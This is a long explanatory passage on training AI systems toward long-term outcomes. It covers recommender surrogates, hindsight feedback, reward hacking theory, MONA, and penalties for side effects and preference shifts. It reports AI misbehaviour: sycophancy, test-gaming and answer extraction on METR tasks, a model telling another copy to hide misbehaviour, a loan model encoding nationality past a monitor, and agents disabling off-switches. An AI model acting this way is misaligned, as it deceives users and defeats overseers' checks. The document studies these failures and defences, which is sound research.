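| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent is higher after a year |
| YouTube ranks "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time is 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time is higher after three months |
| Facebook weakens quality rules in its ranking for a test group | Activity is higher by most measures after a month | Activity is lower after two years |

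A coupling penalty that relied on the first month of activity would have pushed each of these systems in the wrong direction. Early and late effects generally agree, but that rule is least reliable for low-quality behaviour with an immediate benefit, which is what the penalty is meant to catch.

The general rule also rests on selective evidence. Companies usually stop experiments that go badly, so there is little long-run evidence about harmful changes. And engineers choose most of the changes they test because they expect them to help users. Training instead searches for whatever raises the surrogate, so it could find disagreements between the surrogate and the long-term outcome more often than ordinary product tests would.

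Sigerson and colleagues recommend learning surrogates from long experiments rather than from records of user behaviour, because active users differ from others in ways that records don't show. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, several methods that used these records gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, some with the wrong sign. But learning a surrogate index only from experiments requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and most platforms have few, though even a handful is enough to test an existing index.

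*Targeting for Long-Term Outcomes* (2020) compared policies for offering promotional discounts at the *Boston Globe*, some trained on early revenue and one on a surrogate index for revenue over 18 months. The study found that, after the first month of data, the index estimated the discounts' effect about as well as the actual 18-month revenue did. The policy trained on the index detectably beat the existing policy, while those trained on revenue over the first one to six months did not. Because these policies differed in their training target, the comparison bears directly on the value of a long-term reward term. The index-trained policy also performed much like one trained on the true outcome, although Sigerson and colleagues point out that this last comparison had little statistical power.

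### Podcast recommendations at Spotify

Spotify has tested a long-term term on far more people. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a system that recommends podcasts the user has never heard. The old version chose the show that the user was most likely to play. The new one chooses the show with the highest value of

score = chance of listening × (1 + predicted return days)

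Return days are the days a user comes back to a show within 60 days of first playing it. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of trying show A and would return to it on two days, and a 6% chance of trying show B and would return to it on nine. The old version recommends A. The new version multiplies the chance of trying each show by one plus the number of return days, so it scores A at 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 and B at 0.06 × 10 = 0.60, and recommends B.

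The score needs no λ because it measures both parts in days of listening. As with the gates described earlier, multiplication keeps the long-term part from counting on its own. A show scores zero for someone who will never try it, even if that person would have become a devoted listener.

A separate model predicts return days from the user's tastes. It is trained on data from everyone who discovered the show anywhere in the app at least 60 days earlier, including through search. This relies on people returning to a show equally often however they discovered it, which is a version of Prentice's condition. In the first live test, the model's predictions matched actual listening almost perfectly.

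That test ran for a week in twelve markets. Each user received one recommendation in a banner on the home screen, and the researchers measured listening to the recommended show over 60 days. For 37% of users, all the versions under test picked the same show. Among the rest, the long-term score increased minutes of listening by 81% and days of listening by 32%, compared with the old version. Fewer people tried the recommended show, as expected from a policy that gives up some immediate reward for later listening.

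Both versions used the same estimate of the chance of listening, so the predicted return days account for the whole difference. Few other live experiments isolate the effect of a long-term component this clearly. But the experiment measured listening only to the recommended show, and some of that listening could have replaced other podcasts.

A larger test answered part of this objection. For nine weeks, the two scores were used to rank a row of recommendations on the home screen, chosen from tens of thousands of shows. In the eighth week, users whose row was ranked by the long-term score listened to 1.7% more minutes of podcasts overall than users with the other score. They spent 6.2% more time on newly discovered shows during the first six weeks, and the number who found a show they kept listening to was 5.4% higher. The gains took weeks to appear, so a short experiment would have underestimated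 them.

Optimising a user's total listening directly would have been much harder. Maystre and colleagues compare it to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. In their illustrative tests, splitting the prediction of listening to the recommended show into two parts, as the score does, required up to 120,000 times less data than more general methods. Earlier reinforcement-learning recommender systems avoided the problem by looking less far into the future. Two that Maystre and colleagues cite used discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9, which give effective horizons of about 1.7 and 10 recommendations.

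These results show that a term for long-term outcomes can improve a policy's choices. They provide less evidence about short-term takeover during training, because Spotify fitted its predictions to past data and then ranked shows by the score. Training a policy by trial and error against the predicted return days for thousands of updates would have tested the predictions much harder. Return days also measure habit rather than satisfaction, and people can form listening habits they later regret.

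### Predicting before the 60 days are over

The system had no estimate of return days for shows released less than 60 days ago, so it gave them all the same default value. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) replaced this default with a prediction that improves every day.

The method uses past shows to estimate the average share of listeners who return on each of the 60 days, how much that share varies between shows, and how strongly the early days predict the later ones. The averages are the starting estimates for a new show, and the method updates all 60 as the show's first listeners come back or don't.

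Suppose that, for past shows, an average of 20% of listeners returned on day 7 and 10% on day 50, with standard deviations between shows of 5 and 4 percentage points and a correlation of 0.8. A new show has a return rate of 30% on day 7, measured on so many listeners that chance hardly matters. The expected rate on day 50 rises to

10% + 0.8 × (4/5) × (30% − 20%) = 16.4%

With fewer listeners, the day-7 figure is less reliable, so the estimate should move less. If chance variation were as large as the real variation between shows, the estimate would rise only half as far, to 13.2%.

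Zhang and colleagues first compared learning methods in a simulation built from real listening records for 200 shows. One method used only whether listeners came back the next day, and it chose worse shows throughout. Another waited for complete 60-day counts and did about as badly until the first ones arrived. A third updated daily and did almost as well as an imaginary method that received every outcome immediately. But it did no better than waiting when the researchers replaced the patterns learned from past shows with uninformative starting values.

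They then ran a two-month live test with hundreds of millions of users. The control group already had the long-term score from the earlier system, with its 60-day wait. The other group had the same score with daily updates. These are the changes per recommendation shown:

| Measure | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| New listeners | nearly +30% | slight decrease |
| Days of listening over 60 days | over +50% | +7% |
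| Minutes of listening over 60 days | over +50% | over +10% |

The two groups saw almost the same number of recommendations, including for recent shows, so the gains came from choosing better shows for each user. Both groups had the term for long-term outcomes, so the test isolates the benefit of estimating that term sooner, not the benefit of including it. The test counted only listening that followed directly from a recommendation, while the earlier nine-week test counted all podcast listening. After further tests, Spotify adopted the method for podcast recommendations worldwide.

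### Video recommendations

In 2022, Yuyan Wang and co-authors at Google studied five viewing patterns as surrogates for later use of a large video service. Maystre and colleagues summarise the patterns as diversity, repeated consumption, high-quality consumption, persistent topics and return visits to particular pages. Training the recommender to encourage such patterns, rather than immediate engagement alone, improved some of the longer-term outcomes. Unlike Spotify's return days, these patterns don't contain the later outcome itself, so their usefulness depends on whether encouraging them also causes people to come back. It may not, because people may watch more varied videos as a result of already liking the service.

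Researchers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, treated one user response as the main objective and the others as constraints, instead of combining them all in one reward (*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, 2023). Responses arrive at different rates and need different horizons, so each response has its own critic and can have its own discount factor.

The first stage trains a separate policy for each of the other responses. The second trains the policy for the main response and keeps it close to the policies from the first stage. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022) gives the formula. When the main policy π₁ learns from a video it has shown, part of the weight on that example is

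(π₂/π₁)^w₂ × (π₃/π₁)^w₃ × …

where each π is the probability that a policy would show the video, and the exponents w add up to 1. Suppose there are two other policies with equal exponents, and the main policy shows a video 10% of the time. If the others would show it 40% and 10% of the time, the factor is √4 × √1 = 2, so the main policy learns twice as much from that example.

This design ties the policies together rather than subtracting a penalty from the reward. Its constraints protect other user responses, which may also be immediate, so it protects a long-term outcome only if one of those responses predicts it. The 2023 paper reports gains in live experiments, and the company deployed the method. But the method also introduces separate critics and two-stage training, so a gain over the previous system doesn't show how much the constraint contributed.

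### Chat assistants trained on immediate approval

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that its changes had weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour.

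The update gave more weight to a short-term reward, which reduced the relative weight of everything that opposed it. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the case isn't a controlled experiment. The company thought that changes which looked beneficial individually might have caused the problem in combination.

The shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues trained on end-of-conversation ratings show the same problem in a controlled setting. The researchers' remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the evaluator's rating. After the simulated customer decides what to buy, a language model simulates the result, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed, and the evaluator sees this result before rating the assistant.

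An immediate rating depends on the customer's expectations, which the assistant can raise by exaggerating. The model that simulates the result doesn't need to see the conversation, so exaggeration can't influence its prediction. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant therefore has no incentive to mislead, even if the simulation is inaccurate. This holds for claims about a product, but the assistant could still learn to recommend products that the simulation consistently overrates.

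They measured the real value of each purchase to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. These results are for an assistant with 7 billion parameters, trained with PPO:

| When the evaluator rated the assistant | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Real value |
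|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a result simulated by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a result simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the model was trained on immediate ratings, the average customer would have been much better off buying nothing. Training on hindsight ratings made the average customer's outcome better than buying nothing, and most of the benefit remained when a much smaller model simulated the results.

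Liang and colleagues also tested two 8-billion-parameter assistants with 200 people, 100 for each assistant. Participants shopped for a product that had to meet a stated requirement, then rated the assistant. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

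| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Before the result, people rated the two assistants almost equally, so a company that relied on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

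The models, tasks and training method were otherwise the same, so the comparison isolates the timing of the feedback. It doesn't test a coupling penalty in the narrow sense, because the later rating replaced the immediate one instead of being weighed against it. The result also came moments after the decision, and participants hadn't spent their own money or used the product over time.

How much of the future the evaluator has to see depends on the discount factor. Liang and colleagues prove that, if the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the estimated difference in value between two policies is wrong by at most

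γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 for N = 0, about 1.1 for N = 20 and 0.05 for N = 50. One simulated result is therefore enough for advice about buying a television, where the main consequence is immediate, but advice about a career or an illness might require a much longer simulation.

### Scoring a reply by the rest of the conversation

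Immediate ratings can also make an assistant too quick to answer. A user who asks for help with an article may not say what tone they want, and a complete draft can look more helpful than a clarifying question even if the user then has to rewrite it. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores each reply by its expected effect on the rest of the conversation.

During training, a second language model plays the user. For each candidate reply, the system simulates several ways in which the conversation could continue, scores each one, and uses the average as the reward. The score for a conversation is

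task result − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

The task result compares the final document, program or answer with a reference. An automated judge scores engagement from 0 to 1. The middle term is a coupling penalty on conversation length, capped so that it can't outweigh the rest. The cap prevents a long conversation from making every reply score badly, but it also removes the incentive to be brief once the conversation reaches the limit, which would be 1,000 tokens if λ were 0.001.

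Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on three kinds of task. This table compares the original model, the same model with an instruction to ask clarifying questions, and the best-known of their trained versions, which kept learning from new simulated conversations:

| Measure | Original | Instructed | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of document to the target | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
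| Programs that passed the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics answers correct | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Engagement in document tasks | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper reports an average relative gain of 18.5% in task performance over the best untrained version, with absolute gains of between 1.8 and 4 points. Engagement rose much more, but this is less surprising because training rewarded engagement as scored by one automated judge, and the test measured it with another.

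In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%, so longer conversations alone don't explain the higher satisfaction. But the comparison models had not received this training, so the study tested the look-ahead, the engagement reward and the length penalty together.

A separate experiment on the document tasks comes closer to isolating the effect of looking ahead. Wu and colleagues applied the same kinds of score to the immediate reply alone, then to simulations of one, two and three further turns. Looking ahead improved the documents, shortened the conversations and increased engagement, and looking further ahead generally helped more. Three turns is still a short horizon, though. Rewards based on it can favour a question that saves the user a rewrite ten minutes later, but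 they don't measure whether the same person still finds the assistant useful next month.

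## Can the long-horizon term be gamed, and when is a short horizon safer?

A longer horizon lets an agent plan for a later result, but it also lets the agent gain by interfering with how the designer measures that result. Suppose the support agent in the ticket example also writes the notice that customers receive when it closes a ticket, and can bury the link for reopening it. If a buried link makes half of the customers with a failed fix give up, the measured reopening rates halve, to 30% and 5%. With λ = 1, the average rewards per ticket are:

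| Notice | Shallow fix | Thorough fix |
|---|---|---|
| Clear link | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Buried link | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The policy that earns the most reward is to make a shallow fix and bury the link. Writing the notice earns no direct reward. Training reinforces burying the link only because fewer customers then reopen their tickets, and reopened tickets affect the reward only through the coupling penalty. Without the penalty, the agent would still make shallow fixes, but hiding them would not increase its reward.

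Other long-horizon proxies can be gamed too. Sun and colleagues' software-repair agent, for example, learned to submit empty patches, which drew a smaller penalty than submitting nothing.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that very few proxies can leave out details of the true reward without ever ranking a worse policy above a better one. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if switching from some policy to another raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return. A tie under either reward doesn't count.

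In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, this proxy reward ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning only the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks them the other way round. If the owner rewards it for both the attic and the bedroom, there is no such conflict.

The second proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, which leaves it eight possible policies. Suppose it could also clean a room some of the time. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, would earn 0.5 under both rewards. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 40% of the time would earn 0.4 under the proxy and 1.4 under the true reward, so the two rewards would rank these policies in opposite orders.

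Skalse and colleagues' main theorem generalises this. If two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, and neither gives every policy the same score, they must rank all policies identically. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. A penalty for abandoning an earlier plan fits this only if the situation includes a record of the plan. The set of policies must also contain an "open set", which roughly means that it includes some policy and all others with sufficiently similar action probabilities. The result still holds when we consider only policies that score close to the best on the proxy.

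The proof relies on expected return being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later visits counting for less. The weights are the rewards. If the policy can shift these frequencies in every direction, two such sums rise and fall together under every small shift only when they have the same weights, up to a positive multiple and differences that affect all policies equally.

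In the ticket example, suppose each reopened ticket costs the company 2, but the company trains the agent with λ = 1. The agent can make a shallow fix, make a thorough fix or ignore the ticket.

| Choice | Training reward (λ = 1) | True reward (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow fix | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Thorough fix | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ignore | 0 | 0 |

These rewards are hackable, because an agent that switches from ignoring tickets to making shallow fixes gains training reward but does harm. Only λ = 2 would rank every mixture of the three choices correctly. But both rewards rank the thorough fix highest, so an agent whose training reaches the best policy will choose it.

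Optimising a hackable proxy could therefore lower the true reward at some point, but won't necessarily. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. The definition also counts policies that do badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, which training is unlikely to find. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a language model, because its network can't represent every small change to its behaviour.

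For a finite list of policies, a useful imperfect proxy always exists if the policies' visit frequencies don't all lie on one line. Skalse and colleagues' original result omitted this condition, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added it. With only two policies, for instance, the condition fails, and any proxy that ranks one above the other either matches the true reward's ranking or reverses it.

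*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference. If the reference policy picks each of the three choices equally often, its true reward is 0.10. Training with λ = 1 leads to thorough fixes, which have a true reward of 0.50, so that training reward is not hackable. Training with λ = 0.5 leads to shallow fixes, which have a true reward of −0.20, so that training reward is hackable, even though it also correlates positively with the true reward. This definition is useful to a designer who wants to know whether λ is good enough rather than exactly right.

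### Cheating on long tasks

Many designers use task completion as their long-horizon proxy, but the agent may be able to fool the check for completion. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, ran into this problem when it tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

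The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Detected cheating counts as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measure of the model's abilities. Even in the lowest estimate, any undetected cheating still counts as success. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

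METR's results show how unreliable task completion could be as part of a reward. A gate that released the reward for every apparent success would have rewarded the cheating too. METR tested a finished model, though, so its results don't show what training taught it to cheat.

Penalising detected cheating might teach a model to hide it. METR warns that if future models misbehave less visibly, they may have learned to evade monitoring. It already saw reason for concern in incidents OpenAI reported, including a model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

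### MONA's training rule

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a design that doesn't require anyone to detect the cheating. It targets multi-step reward hacks, in which the high return requires at least two steps, such as the buried link followed by a shallow fix.

MONA drops later rewards from the sum that the agent maximises and adds an approval score:

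value of an action = immediate reward + approval

An overseer, either a person or another model, gives the approval by estimating how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can think hard about the future but must not look at what the action led to.

In the ticket example, MONA would score the notice and the fix separately. An overseer who knows how often each fix fails would value the shallow one at 0.40 and the thorough one at 0.60, so the agent would learn to make thorough fixes. The agent's reward for the notice would not depend on later drops in reopened tickets, so it would have no incentive to bury the link, even if the overseer missed its absence and gave both notices the same score.

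Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about incentives. At each step, a MONA agent can gain by controlling its current situation, immediate reward or approval, but not by controlling later situations or rewards. So it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the action it is taking now.

MONA's rule resembles Cheng and colleagues' heuristic-guided learning, except that the mixing coefficient stays at zero instead of rising to 1. MONA keeps the horizon short on purpose because the original return may reward a hack.

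### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments, using the same rewards for it and for ordinary reinforcement learning. Only the horizon differed.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write very simple tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. Across ten runs per method, Gemini trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

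In the second experiment, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised mentions of nationality. In the artificial data, cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality always did. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of the rewrite. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it praised the low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it warned about the extremely low margin.

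Farquhar and colleagues changed only nationality to confirm that it affected the decision. The ordinary agent's score dropped sharply, but the MONA agent's didn't. MONA scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality. The monitor had little effect on whether the ordinary agent passed on nationality in code. The agent still did so when the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, probably because the original model already tended not to mention nationality.

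The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, which is meant to limit the agent to one box. A long-horizon agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in only one.

With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but hacking became more likely as the horizon grew. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon that gave good performance without hacking. A designer can therefore choose a horizon between a single step and the whole task.

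These tests support the claim about incentives, but they make the overseer's job easy. Each of the two language model tasks had only two steps. In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from the values of a policy that already solved the task properly, with noise added in some runs. Real overseers often don't have such a policy to consult.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a later reproduction, replaced this ideal overseer with a learned one. In its best calibrated run, the agent never hacked but did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. An agent that rarely succeeds at anything may be too weak to hack. The paper notes that training for about a million steps, as in the original, would show whether performance recovers or hacking returns.

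### What MONA gives up

In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder but proved brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned the move, because an overseer would have disapproved of it. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so nobody needed to approve each move to know that the result was good.

Outcome-based training and MONA fail in opposite ways. Suppose an unfamiliar step gives a reward of −1 now and leads to a reward of 5 later. With γ = 1, the total is 4, so outcome-based training reinforces the step whether the 5 comes from a better repair or from a hidden link. MONA's agent avoids the step in both cases if the overseer expects no benefit from it.

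In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and advised developers to increase monitoring first. GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior suggests that the problem has since become more of a practical concern. Hiding code in an early submission to learn about the tests looks like a multi-step hack, because it helps only if the model later uses what it learned.

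MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps short enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Removing the training incentive also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a model may have acquired other motives or habits elsewhere in training.

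### Foresight and hindsight

Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants are a difficult case for MONA. An overseer who judged the assistants the way customers did before seeing the results would approve of exaggeration at every step. The hindsight ratings that corrected this depend on the kind of outcome information that MONA excludes.

Farquhar and colleagues discuss that work and classify flattering answers as a single-step hack, which MONA was not meant to solve. They argue that feedback based on outcomes creates a different danger. To test this, they had a fixed model make the loan decision and used its result as the approval for the summary. The trained model again learned to signal nationality through tone, and the fixed model responded to that signal.

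Delegating the forecast could have the same effect. If traders in a prediction market noticed the hidden signal, they would correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it would score well. So better reward forecasts don't always make approval safer. The overseer has to judge whether the plan achieves the real aim, rather than how well it will score.

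Hindsight works well for shopping advice, where the assistant has little influence over the simulated result. Foresight is better suited to an agent that can change the evidence over many steps, as the loan model did, because that agent has more to gain by gaming hindsight ratings.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Some penalties protect the future without giving the agent a distant goal. They discourage side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, the agent earns extra reward for leaving its surroundings in a state where it could still do other tasks:

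extra reward = β × D × average of γᴺ over possible future tasks

Here N is the number of steps the agent would need to complete a future task from its current state, and an impossible task counts as 0. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ at every earlier step. Because of D, the agent can't increase its total extra reward by stalling, since waiting forever in one state earns the same total as ending the task there immediately.

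The designer doesn't need to predict the next task. Krakovna and colleagues treated every possible situation as an equally likely goal. Breaking a vase rules out every goal in which the vase is intact, so the agent loses reward for doing so.

Rewarding an agent for keeping future options open can make it interfere with other people. In one simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a piece of sushi towards a customer who will eat it. The agent takes the sushi off the belt because tasks involving the sushi would be impossible once it was eaten.

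This incentive is hard to avoid by choosing the future tasks carefully. In the paper's simplest example, the world can move from one state to another but not back. The agent gains by keeping the world in the first state unless the second is at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as the first to be the future goal, which is 100 times at γ = 0.99.

Krakovna and colleagues solve this with a baseline, the situation that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start. For each future task, they count the steps needed from the agent's actual situation and from the baseline, and use the larger number. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the agent couldn't complete a task involving it from the baseline, so saving the sushi earns no extra reward. They prove that in environments without randomness, no policy earns more of this reward than doing nothing.

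The table compares the method with a reward for being able to return to the starting situation, using the average number of unwanted effects per episode. In Vase, a vase blocks the agent's shortest route. In Box, the agent has to move a box and may push it into a corner. In Coins, the agent collects two coins and may trap two boxes.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
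| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With baseline, estimated by a network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The reward for reversibility failed in Box and Coins because the task required an irreversible step, after which the agent had no more of that reward to lose by causing side effects. The exact future-task method worked in every environment in the table, but it ran out of memory with a third coin and box. The network could handle that version and reduced side effects from 3 to about 1. Even in these tiny worlds, estimating the agent's future ability to do tasks made the protection less reliable.

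### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise an agent for changing its ability to earn other rewards. They call this attainable utility preservation. For each of several auxiliary rewards, let Qᵢ(a) be the most the agent could earn if it took action a now and then pursued that reward. The agent trains on

R − λ × sum of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)| / sum of Qᵢ(doing nothing)

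The auxiliary rewards can be random. Turner and colleagues usually used 30, but five were enough to discourage side effects in one of their grid worlds. Random rewards work because damage, such as a crate stuck in a corner, reduces the agent's ability to do many different things.

The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, because an agent that can't be switched off has more chances to earn every reward. Turner and colleagues tested this with an agent that could disable its off-switch on the way to its goal. The agent disabled the switch when penalised only for losses, but not when it was penalised for both and planned ahead with a perfect model of its world.

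A version without a model to simulate continued inaction failed because it barely penalized the agent for disabling its off switch. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for each step the agent stays on, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and doing nothing now but disabling it on the next step is worth 249, so the penalty is based on a difference of only 1. An agent that simulates continuing to do nothing predicts that it would be switched off, so it measures a difference of about 250.

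A large λ can also stop the agent from completing its task. In these experiments, reaching the goal earned 1 and ended the episode, which reduced all the auxiliary values to zero. The penalty was then exactly λ, leaving a reward of 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, this reward was negative and the agent never finished.

The baseline that a penalty compares against affects whether the agent undoes its own work. Turner and colleagues rewarded an agent for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would destroy it. When the baseline was a world where the agent had never acted, the agent kept being penalized for the rescued vase, so it collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. They avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

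Krakovna and colleagues found a case where the step-by-step baseline does harm. An agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of what happens by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. It would have a reason if the comparison were with the start of the task. An agent should reverse an unwanted side effect and keep the intended result, but neither baseline distinguishes between the two.

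### Penalising changes in people's preferences

Recommenders can increase later engagement by changing what people want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied this with simulated users whose tastes changed in response to recommendations. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so the recommender could get more engagement by steering users toward those tastes.

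The penalty needs an estimate of how people's preferences would have changed without the recommender. Carroll and colleagues used two rough substitutes, each user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations. They scored every recommended item by how much the user would have liked it under each set of preferences, then added both scores to ordinary engagement, weighting all three equally. Up to a constant factor, the total equals engagement minus a coupling penalty, which is a third of the gap between engagement and each score.

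The table compares recommenders that looked only at the next response with ones trained on the whole ten-step interaction. All scores are totals averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

| Training | Engagement | Score under initial preferences | Score under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
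| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender increased engagement and moved users' preferences much further than the short-horizon one did. The short-horizon recommender still pushed preferences in the same direction, so a short horizon alone didn't prevent the problem. With the penalty, the long horizon gave the highest sum because the recommender could plan to avoid gradual shifts.

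The penalised recommenders trained on the same sum that the table reports, which partly explains why their sums are higher. Adding the penalty to the long-horizon recommender cut engagement by 30%, a large loss for a company that depends on engagement. The researchers also designed the simulation to reward manipulation. In further tests, the penalty worked nearly as well when the recommender trained on a learned model of the users, which makes the method more practical because nobody can observe real users' preferences directly. But the model still needed an assumption about how users choose items, and no real people took part.

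### Choosing between outcomes and approval

The choice depends first on how easily the agent can fake the outcome and how well an overseer can judge individual steps:

| | Overseer judges steps well | Overseer judges steps poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome is hard to fake | Either works; rewarding outcomes can find better plans | Reward the outcome |
| Outcome is easy to fake | Reward approved steps with a short horizon | Limit what the agent can do, or improve the checks |

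Mathematical proofs in Lean are close to the upper right because a computer can verify a proof whose steps a person would struggle to judge. A support agent that writes its own closing notices belongs in the lower left if an experienced employee can judge each notice and each fix.

Potential harm changes the choice even when hacks are rare. Suppose an overseer can't foresee the results of an unfamiliar plan. If it is a hack with probability p, causing harm H, and otherwise brings a gain G, outcome-based training does better on average only when

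(1 − p)G > pH

If 1% of such plans are hacks, a short horizon becomes the better choice only when the harm exceeds 99 times the gain. The harm from a bad ticket repair may be well below that limit, but deleting a customer's records could exceed it. The share of hacks, p, is hard to estimate because a designer can count only detected hacks.

Side-effect penalties can supplement either kind of training when the designer can't list every kind of damage but can say what would happen by default. They also require a way to predict the agent's effects, and the experiments above used only small simulated worlds.

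Sometimes the designer can keep the long horizon by making the outcome harder to fake. If the ticket company writes the closing notice itself, the agent can't bury the link, and a penalty with λ = 1 again favours the thorough fix.
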